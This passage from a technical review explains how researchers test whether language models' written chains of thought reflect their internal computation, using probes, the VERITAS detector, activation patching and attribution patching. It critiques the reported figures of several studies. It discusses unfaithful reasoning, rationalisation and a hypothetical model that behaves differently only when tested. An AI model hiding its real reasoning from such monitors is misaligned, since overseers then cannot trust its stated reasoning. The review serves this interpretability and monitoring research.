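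The probe and the judge seemed to detect different things. On Llama's 144 chains with wrong answers, their scores were almost uncorrelated, and averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the judge alone.

The verifier recipe depends on manufacturing unfaithful chains, and the same experiments test that idea. Angdembay and colleagues told seven models the correct answer to a maths problem and asked for a convincing derivation. Probes trained on these chains could distinguish them from real solutions in all seven models. But the probes from Llama and Qwen gave no reliable signal when applied to the expert-labelled chains.

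Training probes on examples made with hints worked somewhat better. In these examples, a model first got a problem wrong, then got it right after a hint that its chain never mentioned. A Llama probe trained on these chains reached an average AUROC of 0.62 on the expert-labelled wrong answers. A Qwen probe transferred only when its training examples came from logic questions rather than maths.

Even these labels are noisy. Llama solved 59% of the same problems on a second try without the hint, so many of the changed answers may have been due to chance.

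### Labels from interventions on the same model

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) avoided manufactured chains. They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer at once, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. They then labelled each sentence by whether the model had no confident answer yet, had a confident answer that it later dropped, or had its final answer.

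In gpt-oss-20b, confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. The largest rise in a maths chain was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Scalena and colleagues call this sentence the commitment boundary. Finding the boundary in a chain of n sentences takes up to n + 1 runs of the model, so they trained a small probe to predict the labels from the states at the end of each sentence. The probe uses states from the same run that produces the chain.

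After training on maths problems, the probe detected that the model had settled on its answer, without firing too early, in 92% of new maths chains from gpt-oss-20b, 98% from Qwen3-14B and 62% from gemma-4-26B. The rate ranged from 69% to 99% on other maths, logic and science questions. The probe seldom identified the exact sentence where the model settled on its answer, but stopping the chain when the probe fired still cut a median of 35% to 55% of the reasoning on the maths problems.

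The labels come from the model's own behaviour, which makes them better than labels made by editing or reading. But they show only when an answer becomes stable, not which earlier sentences made it stable. Because they rely on truncation, they can also miss a step that affects the answer only through later reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues also left out chains for questions the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and chains that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. The training data therefore largely lacked the chains that the model was most likely to have bypassed from the start. A probe trained on this data is well suited to saving tokens, but it has had little chance to learn to recognize complete bypass.

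### VERITAS and the Jacobian lens

Most probes read a model's internal states at one layer or position. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a detector that tracks how these states change through the layers and along the chain of thought. To compare layers, VERITAS translates their states into words with a method called the Jacobian lens.

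A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the last layer would change if a number in a middle layer changed slightly, including effects on later tokens. Wang and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of ordinary text to get one table, J, for each layer. Multiplying a middle-layer state h by J estimates its effect on the last layer, and the model's usual output step turns the result into probabilities for words:

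> lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J · h ) )

W is the table the model normally uses to score possible next tokens, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The result is roughly a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Because J is an average, it may poorly describe a particular state's effect.

Wang and colleagues paired faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question and divided each chain into five equal stages. For every layer and stage, they found the words that best matched the average difference between the two groups. These "anchor" words included *text*, *provided*, *statement* and *assess*. A simple classifier then uses the strength of the anchors at each layer and stage (*Map*), the average strength of each anchor (*Profile*), and whether changes from one layer or stage to the next continue in the same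 direction (*Dynamics*).

They tested VERITAS on the four parts of *FaithCoT-Bench* and on BonaFide, a set of hinted questions. Their main score is balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful chains. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Average over five sets of questions | States from Qwen3-4B | States from Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.75 | 0.74 |
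| Best competing method | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Language-model judge | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The lead over the judges is little evidence about judges in general, because Wang and colleagues tested only two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and no leading model. Both did little or no better than guessing. The main results also use the best-scoring combination of features. In a later check with fixed settings, the full version's average on *FaithCoT-Bench* with Qwen3-4B fell from 0.72 to 0.67.

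A more serious problem is that VERITAS often reads the states of a model that didn't write the chain. Wang and colleagues fed existing chains through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the states of both. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the *FaithCoT-Bench* chains, and Llama-3.1-8B was one of the four models that wrote them. For a chain by Gemini, VERITAS therefore measures how Llama or Qwen processes Gemini's text. This may be a good way to detect subtle features of the text, but it can't reveal a hidden calculation inside Gemini.

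VERITAS partly carries over to new material. A classifier trained on one part of *FaithCoT-Bench* kept 88% to 90% of its performance on another. But guessing scores 0.5, so a fall from 0.72 to about 0.64 removes more than a third of the classifier's advantage over chance.

### Readable does not mean used

Even a probe on the model that wrote the chain would show only that the model's internal states predict a label. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle and writes "The hypotenuse is 13 cm". Attention can carry the 13 to later positions, and a probe will find it there whether the model adds it to the legs to get 30 or had already computed 30 by the end of the question.

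A probe may also predict the label from something else, such as the difficulty of the problem. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on the question alone, and these still reached an AUROC of about 0.65 on the hint-made examples. The model had not yet written any reasoning, so the probes can't have detected whether it used its steps. The unfaithful examples came from problems that the model had first got wrong, so the probes could have learned to recognise hard questions.

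To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers have to change that information. Angdembay and colleagues tried this on 51 Llama reasoning chains by pushing the residual stream along the direction their probe associated with unfaithfulness. At the strongest setting, 22% of the answers changed, compared with 8% for an equally strong push in a random direction. They treat this as weak evidence because the pushes were large and they tested only one random direction for comparison.

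### Unstable verdicts and identical responses

A verifier's verdict may also depend on chance. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on pairs of chains that differed in ways that shouldn't affect faithfulness, such as paraphrase or translation. They attribute over 80% of the disagreement between verdicts to random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, although they had expected the changes to the chains to cause much of it. Averaging a detector over four seeds nearly matched their own specially trained detector, which gave no verdict on 51% of the chains.

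The 80% figure needs confirmation from other researchers. Mohammad and colleagues state that their detector is less affected by changes such as paraphrase, but in their own figures, these changes account for more of its disagreement (0.074) than of a simpler method's (0.050). The advice to run a verifier several times and report how often its verdict changes is sound either way.

Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on those figures. Let R(M) be the full list of a model M's responses to a chosen set of edits. A detector that sees only these responses has the form

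> D(M) = g( R(M) )

where g is any rule for turning responses into a score. If R(M₁) = R(M₂), then D(M₁) = D(M₂), however clever the rule and however much data the researchers collect with the same edits.

Suppose that, in the triangle problem, one model uses the written 13 in its ordinary run but recalculates it whenever a tester alters or removes it, while another model never uses it. Both answer 30 after every edit, so no verifier based on those responses can tell them apart. A different edit or a probe of their internal states might distinguish them. But training the probe would require examples labelled "used" and "unused", and these edits cannot supply the labels because they give the same result for both models.

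## How do causal tracing and activation patching work on written reasoning?

Activation patching changes a model's internal state without changing the written reasoning. A tester runs the model on two inputs, copies part of its state from one run into the other and observes the output. In the triangle problem, the text can still read "The hypotenuse is 13 cm" while the residual stream at the 13 holds the vector from a run in which the model wrote 15. If the answer shifts to match the 15, the model used that state, which decoding the 13 with a probe can't establish.

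### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing, an early form of the method, dealt with single facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They ran it three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its state at every token and layer.
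2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is large, with three times the standard deviation of such vectors, so the model loses information about the subject and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. Everything after that runs without further changes.

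If P is the probability of the right answer, then

> total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
>
> indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The indirect effect in Paul and colleagues' work passed through a whole chain of thought. Here it passes through a single internal state.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to write the answer there. A large indirect effect can therefore mean that a state holds information the model still has to process, or only the finished answer.

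Noise may also disrupt the mechanism being studied, beyond removing a fact. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with swapping a key word for a similar one, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". A few attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 complete this sentence by copying the name they attend to, and they normally put 58% of their attention on Mary. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the heads worked as before but switched to John, which was now the right answer. Noise disrupted this mechanism, and the heads split their attention, with 26% on Mary and 21% on John.

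On factual recall, noise also produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word swaps did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable word of the same length exists. Researchers still use noise, for example in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

### Restoring a state or replacing it

Denoising puts a clean state into a damaged run to test whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a foreign state into a normal run to test whether the model needed the original. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use these terms in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and warn that the two methods often give different results.

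If a model has two sources for the hypotenuse, such as the written 13 and a memorised fact, replacing one leaves the answer at 30. When both are damaged, restoring either one brings back the 30. If the model instead needs two quantities together, such as the hypotenuse and the short leg, replacing either one changes the answer, and when both are damaged, restoring only one doesn't bring back the 30.

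| | Restore one in a run where both are damaged | Replace one in a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | The answer returns | The answer survives |
| The model needs both | The answer stays wrong | The answer breaks |

Most tests on chains replace states in a normal run, so they can miss redundant steps just as text edits do.

Either patch shows only the effect of the differences between the two inputs. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching finds the states that identify the landmark if the other prompt is about the Louvre, and the states that record the language if it is the same sentence in Italian. The donor for the triangle problem should therefore be a problem about another right triangle with one leg changed. If the donor were a question about a circle, the tester could not tell whether the number or the change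 of topic had altered the answer.

### Predicting a specific new answer

A patch that turns a right answer into a wrong one may only have disrupted the model's computation. In *interchange interventions*, researchers guard against this by predicting which new answer the patch should produce. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network starts by adding the first two and stores their sum at a location L.

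For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. For 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 15. The tester runs it on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the state at L with the one from the run on 4, 5 and 6. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network now adds 4 + 5 to its own 3 and outputs 12. General damage to the network is unlikely to produce 12, and copying the other run's answer would give 15. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the network uses the state at L as the sum of the first two numbers. Geiger and colleagues also construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. An interchange intervention would reveal this lack of effect.

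### How much of the answer came back?

Few patches restore an answer completely, so researchers usually report a recovery score. Suppose the clean prompt is about the Space Needle and the corrupted prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. Before it computes probabilities, a model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The logit difference here is the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris". If it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, then

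> recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the clean result.

The choice of measure affects the score. If Seattle and Paris were the only possible answers, these logit differences would correspond to probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92% for Seattle, and recovery would be 0.93. Probability flattens out near 100%, so the last part of the improvement in logit difference adds little to the score. Using probability also hides components that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already pushed the probability down to 3%, no patch can lower it by more than 3 points. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference for these reasons, as do Heimersheim and Nanda.

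The logit difference has a flaw too. A patch that only breaks the model might make Seattle and Paris equally likely. The difference would then be 0 and the recovery score 2/6 = 0.33, even though the patch restored no knowledge of Seattle. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer's logit separately and computing several measures, since this takes almost no extra work once the runs are done.

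### Patching one step of a chain

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* applies interchange interventions to steps that the model itself wrote. For the triangle, the procedure would be:

1. Ask for the perimeter with legs of 5 and 12 and save the chain. The model always picks the most probable token, so that repeated runs give the same text. Continue only if the answer is 30.
2. Locate the tokens of the step, here the 13 in "The hypotenuse is 13 cm".
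3. Make a donor run with legs of 9 and 12, in which the model writes "The hypotenuse is 15 cm". Locate the 15.
4. Copy the donor's residual stream at those tokens after a chosen layer, say layer 8.
5. Feed the model the original question and its own chain up to the end of the step. When it processes the 13, overwrite the output of layer 8 with the donor's state.
6. Let the model write the rest of the chain and the answer.
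7. Compare the answer with the predicted one, 5 + 12 + 15 = 32.

The donor run ends in 9 + 12 + 15 = 36, so the possible explanations lead to different numbers:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 32 | The model added the donor's hypotenuse to the original legs |
| 30 | The patched state made no difference, or the model got the 13 another way |
| 36 | The patched state carried the donor's perimeter or both of its legs |
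| Anything else | The patch disturbed the calculation |

An answer of 32 is good evidence that the model used the content of that state. An answer of 30 is as ambiguous as it is after a text edit, and after patching the input also still contains the written token 13.

In the paper's experiments, each prompt listed facts about invented names in the form "the r of X is Y". The model had to follow two to six of these facts in sequence, writing down each intermediate name. The donor prompt changed one fact so that a step produced a different name. The original prompt already contained the facts needed to continue from that new name, so a model that read the patched step correctly could reach the predicted answer.

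The score is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider all-or-nothing measures like this good for confirming a specific hypothesis but poor for exploring, since a patch can have a large effect without quite changing the answer. For a finer measure, a tester could stop the patched chain at "The perimeter is 5 + 12 +" and compare the logits of 13 and 15 as the next token.

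### What makes a chain harder than a single fact?

**Unequal lengths.** A triangle with legs of 20 and 99 has a hypotenuse of 101. In models that treat each digit as a token, the donor's step would have three tokens and the original only two. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* keeps every name to three tokens or fewer, lines up the two steps at their last tokens and ignores any left over. This probably loses little if the last token's state already contains information from the earlier ones, but this isn't guaranteed. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) handles prompts of different lengths by keeping the response fixed and matching positions within it.

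As with text edits, the tester has to cut the chain after the step so the model can't copy the 13 or the 30 from later lines. The tester also has to patch any earlier mention of the 13 separately.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer where it is applied. If a patch changes a written 13 to 15 by replacing the vectors that enter the first layer, it has the same effect as editing the text. A patch after layer 8 differs from a text edit because the earlier layers at that position still hold the original 13, and later tokens can attend to it there. Patching a later layer leaves more layers where the original value is available, so a late patch that doesn't change the answer is weak evidence that the step went unused. The effects reported in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* fade in later layers.

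**Cached states.** The software stores the vectors through which attention reads earlier positions, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The patch has to be in place when the model first processes the step, so that the stored vectors reflect the donor's 15. A later change to the state would leave the old vectors in storage, and the model would keep reading the 13. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses a hook, a small program attached to one part of the model, to replace that part's output as the model processes the prompt. The model then writes up to 4,096 more tokens as usual.

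### One position or a whole span?

A tester can patch just the number or the whole sentence. Patching the number is more specific, but attention may already have copied the original 13 to "cm" or the full stop, and the patch would leave those copies in place. Patching the sentence replaces them but also brings in more of the donor's context.

Some researchers copy a single hidden state from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), the model solves a question step by step and then answers it directly in a separate run. The researchers copy the state at one token of the chain to the last position of the direct-answer prompt, just before the model starts to write. If the model now answers correctly, the state held enough information to make the difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving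 Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this test to label every state in a chain, even when the chain ended in a wrong answer, because some of its states may still lead to the right one.

This test shows what a state contains, but not that the model used the state when it wrote the original chain, because the patch inserts the state in a place where it didn't occur during that run.

Patching a single state or component may also be too little to change the answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took the outputs of single attention heads at each token of a chain and inserted them into a direct-answer run, right after the words "The answer is". No single head moved the output meaningfully towards the result with a chain. They then patched the most influential heads from different kinds of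 word, such as verbs and numbers, at the same time.

The position matters just as much. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied a tiny model that reasons through six internal vectors instead of written steps. The model had to combine two inputs into an intermediate result, then combine that result with a third input. When the second input was corrupted, restoring the clean state at the start of the reasoning recovered up to 100% of the answers. Recovery was about 80% at the first of the six vectors, about 70% at the second in the earlier layers, and 0% at later vectors. When the third input was corrupted, restoring any of the six vectors recovered nothing, while restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered everything. A tester who tried only the last few vectors would have concluded that the model didn't use its internal reasoning.

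Patching several layers at once raises a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a group of adjacent layers typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects from restoring each layer alone. They recommend starting with single layers and treating a group's result as a joint effect.

### Control patches

A control patch shows how often the result would appear if the step had no special role. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* uses three such controls and a fourth that estimates the highest rate a tester could expect. The last column gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

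| Patch | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | Inserts the donor's states somewhere outside the steps | 11.3% of answers match the prediction |
| Unrelated donor | Inserts a name from another question that does not appear in this one | 1% to 15% of answers are that name |
| After the answer | Patches once the model has already answered | 0% of answers change |
| Original fact | Patches the fact in the prompt and has the model write a new chain | 83% of answers match the prediction |

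Patching after the answer mainly checks for programming errors. Patching from the unrelated donor tests whether the model simply repeats whatever name the patch contains. Patching the original fact changes the information at its source, yet 17% of these patches failed to produce the predicted answer. Testers should therefore compare the rate for a written step with 83%, not 100%.

The random-position rate of 11.3% is harder to interpret because the inserted state still contains the donor's name, which the model may sometimes use even at the wrong position. The rate may therefore include more than the general disturbance caused by the insertion, so subtracting it gives a cautious estimate of how much the position of the step matters.

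Dura and colleagues also patched in states from chains for different problems. These states still moved the output towards the result with a chain, though less than states from the matching chain did, whereas random states did not. Part of what a chain's state carries is therefore common to many chains, and an experiment that used only a matching donor would have attributed all of it to the reasoning on that problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) similarly requires the matching patch of attention heads to have a larger effect than two controls: a donor that follows the same rule with different tokens, and an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

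Controls can't exclude every artefact, because patching selected directions within a state may affect the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains.

### Following a single path

Like a text edit, an ordinary patch can affect the answer directly or through later lines. *Path patching* separates these routes by letting the change reach only one chosen receiver.

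*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about John and Mary, does this in stages. The researchers first save the model's activations on the original and donor prompts. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender set to its donor value and all other attention heads frozen at their original values, and save what the receiver would now compute. Freezing the other heads removes every route that passes through them. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replace only the receiver's value with the saved one, and measure the output. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the technique into a framework for testing claims about which routes matter.

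In a chain of thought, the sender could be the model's internal state at the written 13, and the receiver its state just before the final 30. This works only while the text stays fixed. Once the model writes new lines, the change can also affect the receiver through the tokens the model chooses, so freezing internal states no longer isolates the direct effect of the sender on the receiver.

### 216 runs for one question

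Patching each step of a six-step chain at each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers takes 6 × 36 = 216 patched runs, and a random-position control for each brings the total to 432. Every run has to generate the rest of the chain. For one of the 144-sentence chains in *Thought Anchors*, which come from a 48-layer model, patching every sentence at every layer would take 144 × 48 = 6,912 patched runs. At about 2,100 tokens per run, the total is roughly 15 million tokens, half as many as resampling uses.

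Testing smaller components takes far more computing time. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per token position to test the attention heads of a model with half a billion parameters, so a chain of 200 tokens would take about 100 minutes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in a 70-billion-parameter model. Most researchers therefore test only some layers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for example, uses three late ones.

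*Attribution patching* replaces most of these runs with an estimate. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a linear approximation based on gradients. A gradient records how much the output would change if each number in a state changed slightly. The estimated effect of a patch is

> estimate = (donor state − original state) · gradient of the output at the original state

One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for all states. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses the same formula to score the connections between components.

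Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect by assuming that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the donor state. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and puts 99.8% of its attention on the written step. If a patch lowers the step's attention score by 8, its share falls to about 12%, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 2 percentage points because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point. Kramár and colleagues found many important components that attribution patching had missed for this reason. They also found cases where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled, which makes small errors matter more. If the true effects are +5 and −4.5, overestimating the size of the second by 10% reduces the apparent total from 0.5 to 0.05.

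Their improved version recalculates the attention weights exactly and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to reveal effects that would otherwise cancel out. They recommend using the estimates to rank components, then checking the highest-ranked ones with real patches.

More recent work tries to predict or correct attribution patching's errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the patched component. They use the curvature of that response to calculate a correction, then divide the correction by the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Correcting the doubtful estimates takes about three times as long as an ordinary backward pass. A version that works in five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

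Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a small number of real patches to correct attribution patching's estimates. On a single prompt, many of the errors are in the same direction, so the median error in a sample can be used to correct the other estimates. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same amount of computation to check the largest estimates.

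Even with these corrections, the main obstacle to using attribution patching on chains is that gradients can't pass through the model's choice of each token, because that choice is discrete. A tester can hold the text fixed up to "5 + 12 +" and estimate how every earlier state affects the choice between 13 and 15. But to find out whether a patch would lead the model to write different later steps, the tester still has to make the patch and let the model write.

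## What has activation patching found about written steps?

Patching experiments on the same model can give very different impressions of how much its answers depend on its written reasoning. When *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* swapped the state at a written step in Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted one 77% of the time. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, replacing the states of that model's written reasoning did no more damage than replacing states elsewhere. The two experiments used different problems and different measures of success.

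### Swapping one name in a series of lookups

The 77% comes from the problems with invented names, which take two to six lookups. The researchers made 250 of them, 50 for each number of lookups. They kept only the runs in which the model gave the right answer in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | Answers that match the prediction |
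|---|---|
| Edit the written name | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch the written step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the written step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position outside the steps | 11.3% |

This is good evidence that Qwen3-4B uses the names it has written. The effect disappears by layer 20 of 36, probably because earlier layers have already passed the relevant information to later tokens.

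Counting only the predicted answers probably understates how many steps matter. Up to 19% of the patches on written steps changed the answer to one that wasn't predicted. Some of those patches may have disrupted the model's computation generally, but in other cases the model may have used the new name and then made a mistake in a later lookup.

The researchers treat the 83% as an upper bound and state that patching a written step reaches about 96% of it. Their rounded figures give 93% at layer 8 (76.9 / 83) and 94% at layer 4. More importantly, 83% can't be the upper bound for every kind of change, because text edits reach 88.2%. The layer-8 patch reaches 87% of that figure.

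### Do text edits overstate, or do patches understate?

The researchers also compared text edits and layer-8 patches step by step. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14, a net difference of 11.4 percentage points. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model's answer depends on its steps and advise treating scores from such edits as upper bounds. One of their reasons is that a model given an altered step may simply be rereading its own text.

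But a written step can influence an answer when the model rereads it, as when it goes back to a written name to choose its next lookup. An edited name in the middle of the chain could hardly lead to the predicted answer unless the model reread it.

The patch may instead understate the influence, because it leaves the original name readable in the layers below the patch, while a text edit changes the name at every layer. The success rate falls from 88.2% for text edits to 78.3% for patches at layer 4 and 76.9% at layer 8, as would be expected if patches at later layers leave more of the original name in place. Some patches also miss part of a name when the two names differ in length. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that a text edit appears in the model's input while a patch does not.

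A tester could check this explanation by inserting the donor's states at every layer of the step at once. If the success rate rose to about 88%, the gap would come from patching only one layer. Until someone runs that test, the results are at least as consistent with the patch understating the step's influence as with the edit overstating it.

The gap also depends on the length of the problem, falling from 20.2 points for two lookups to 6.6 for six. The patch rate stays between 75% and 79% throughout, so the narrowing must come from text edits working less often on longer problems. One likely reason is that the last name in each chain is also the final answer, so after an edit to that step, the model only has to copy the name. That step is half of the steps in a two-lookup problem but only a sixth in a six-lookup problem.

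### The smaller model and longer problems

Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer after 67.6% of text edits and 54.8% of activation patches at its best middle layer. With patching, the rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six. The researchers conclude that as problems get longer, this weaker model's written reasoning becomes narration that doesn't influence its answers.

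The model's mistakes could produce the same fall. After a patch to the first of six steps, the model has to get five more lookups right to reach the predicted answer. Suppose it always uses the changed name but gets each later lookup right only 80% of the time. Averaged over patches to each step, it would reach the predicted answer 90% of the time on problems with two lookups and 61% of the time on problems with six, even though it relied on the written steps equally in both.

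The success rate for text edits was 9 to 19 points higher than for patches at every length, so text edits too must have succeeded much less often on the longest problems. To tell whether the model relied less on the written steps or made more mistakes, a tester would need the success rate for patching the original fact in Qwen3-1.7B at each length, since that shows how often the model can reach the predicted answer at all.

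### Replacing the states of a whole chain

*Bypassing the Rationale* first appeared as *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026), with experiments on smaller models. That version introduced a score called CoT-mediated influence, later renamed the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). The score measures how much probability the answer loses when a tester replaces the states at all the chain's tokens with states from a prompt that has no chain. As a control, the tester does the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the chain.

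> D(chain) = max(0, log P(answer) − log P(answer after the chain patch))
>
> D(control) = max(0, log P(answer) − log P(answer after the control patch))
>
> CMI = max(0, D(chain) − D(control)) / (D(chain) + D(control))

The denominator has a tiny minimum value to prevent division by zero. If the chain patch lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control patch lowers it by 0.2, the CMI is (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call 1 − CMI the bypass score, so a CMI of 0 counts as complete bypass.

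The formula turns every negative value into zero, so a zero can mean that the chain patch had no effect, that it made the answer more probable (which is also an influence), or that it made the answer much less probable but the control patch did so at least as much. The zero for Qwen3-4B in the later version therefore doesn't rule out that patching the chain made the answer less probable.

Clipping negative values to 0 can make a real effect look like no effect, and it also raises averages. If the chain has no special influence and chance alone gives +0.3 in half of the measurements and −0.3 in the other half, the true average is 0 but the clipped average is 0.15. A small positive average after clipping may therefore be noise.

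A high score also doesn't mean that the effect is large. If the control has no effect, the score is 1 whether the chain patch makes the answer slightly less probable or a thousand times less probable. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set a minimum total effect to exclude the smallest cases, but they acknowledge that this threshold may also exclude weak influence in early layers.

### Eight prompts and a misleading baseline

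The first version's main experiment tested one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on eight prompts. Three logic prompts scored 0.37, 0.56 and 0, and three arithmetic prompts scored 0.08, 0 and 0.13. Two prompts asking which country Paris is the capital of scored 0. The text reports a mean of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, but the listed scores have a mean of 0.142 and a maximum of 0.564.

These scores are averages over layers, so they can hide an effect concentrated in some of the layers. The arithmetic prompt that averaged 0.08 scored 1 at some groups of layers. On one of the logic prompts that scored 0, the control patches also did a lot of damage, so the score reflects how easily patching disrupted the run more than it reflects the model ignoring its written steps.

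The researchers wrote the chains themselves, so the experiment tests how a model processes reasoning supplied to it. The published prompts also end with the answer, for example "Final answer: France". The model gave "France" a log-probability of −12.3, a probability of about 1 in 220,000, which is implausibly low for such an easy question. The score probably measured whether the model would write "France" a second time. A chain could strongly affect the first "France" while having little effect on a repetition.

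Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also compared two models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. The chain's influence peaked in the first three layers of DialoGPT-large, an old dialogue model with about 800 million parameters, and in the last quarter of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both models had low scores overall. The researchers suggest that larger models use the chain earlier, but this comparison can't support that because the two models are similar in size and were trained very differently.

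On ten questions about common misconceptions, the researchers replaced the chain's states with noise instead of states from another prompt. They scored a true and a false answer to each question, and 17 of the 20 scores were exactly 0. The highest was 0.0092, for a false answer whose true counterpart scored 0.0015. They call this difference evidence of rationalisation, but such a small difference on one question is far too weak to support that conclusion.

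### One state that rescues a direct answer

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* patched activations from a chain-of-thought run into a direct-answer run on GSM8K maths problems.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with a chain | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Right when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Questions on which at least one patch gave the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

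Llama's chain ended in a wrong answer on 211 questions. For all but six of them, at least one patch produced the right answer. The researchers infer that a failed chain often still contains the information needed to solve the problem.

The result in the last row of the table is easy to reach, because one success among thousands of patches is enough. A chain of 180 tokens tested at 16 layers allows 2,880 patches. If each had an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.7% of the time. The success rate of single patches is more informative. In Llama, it ranged from 18% to 33% depending on the layer, and it averaged about 13% on failed chains.

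As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The patch still worked 20.7% of the time. All the original patches had worked, so the content of the states matters. But the random vectors still produced roughly 13,500 successes, an average of 135 per question. If these were spread over most of the questions, random vectors alone would "recover" most of the answers by the any-patch standard.

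### Present in the chain, but not necessarily used

The patched run still contains the question, so the model can solve the problem from scratch, and it often does. The prompt asks for only the answer, but many patches made Llama write out some working first, and these patches succeeded most often.

| What Llama wrote after the patch | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
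| A short piece of reasoning | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched Llama gave only an answer, it scored little higher than the 8.7% it got without a patch. Much of the patch's benefit may therefore come from switching the model into reasoning, and the inserted state may supply little of the solution.

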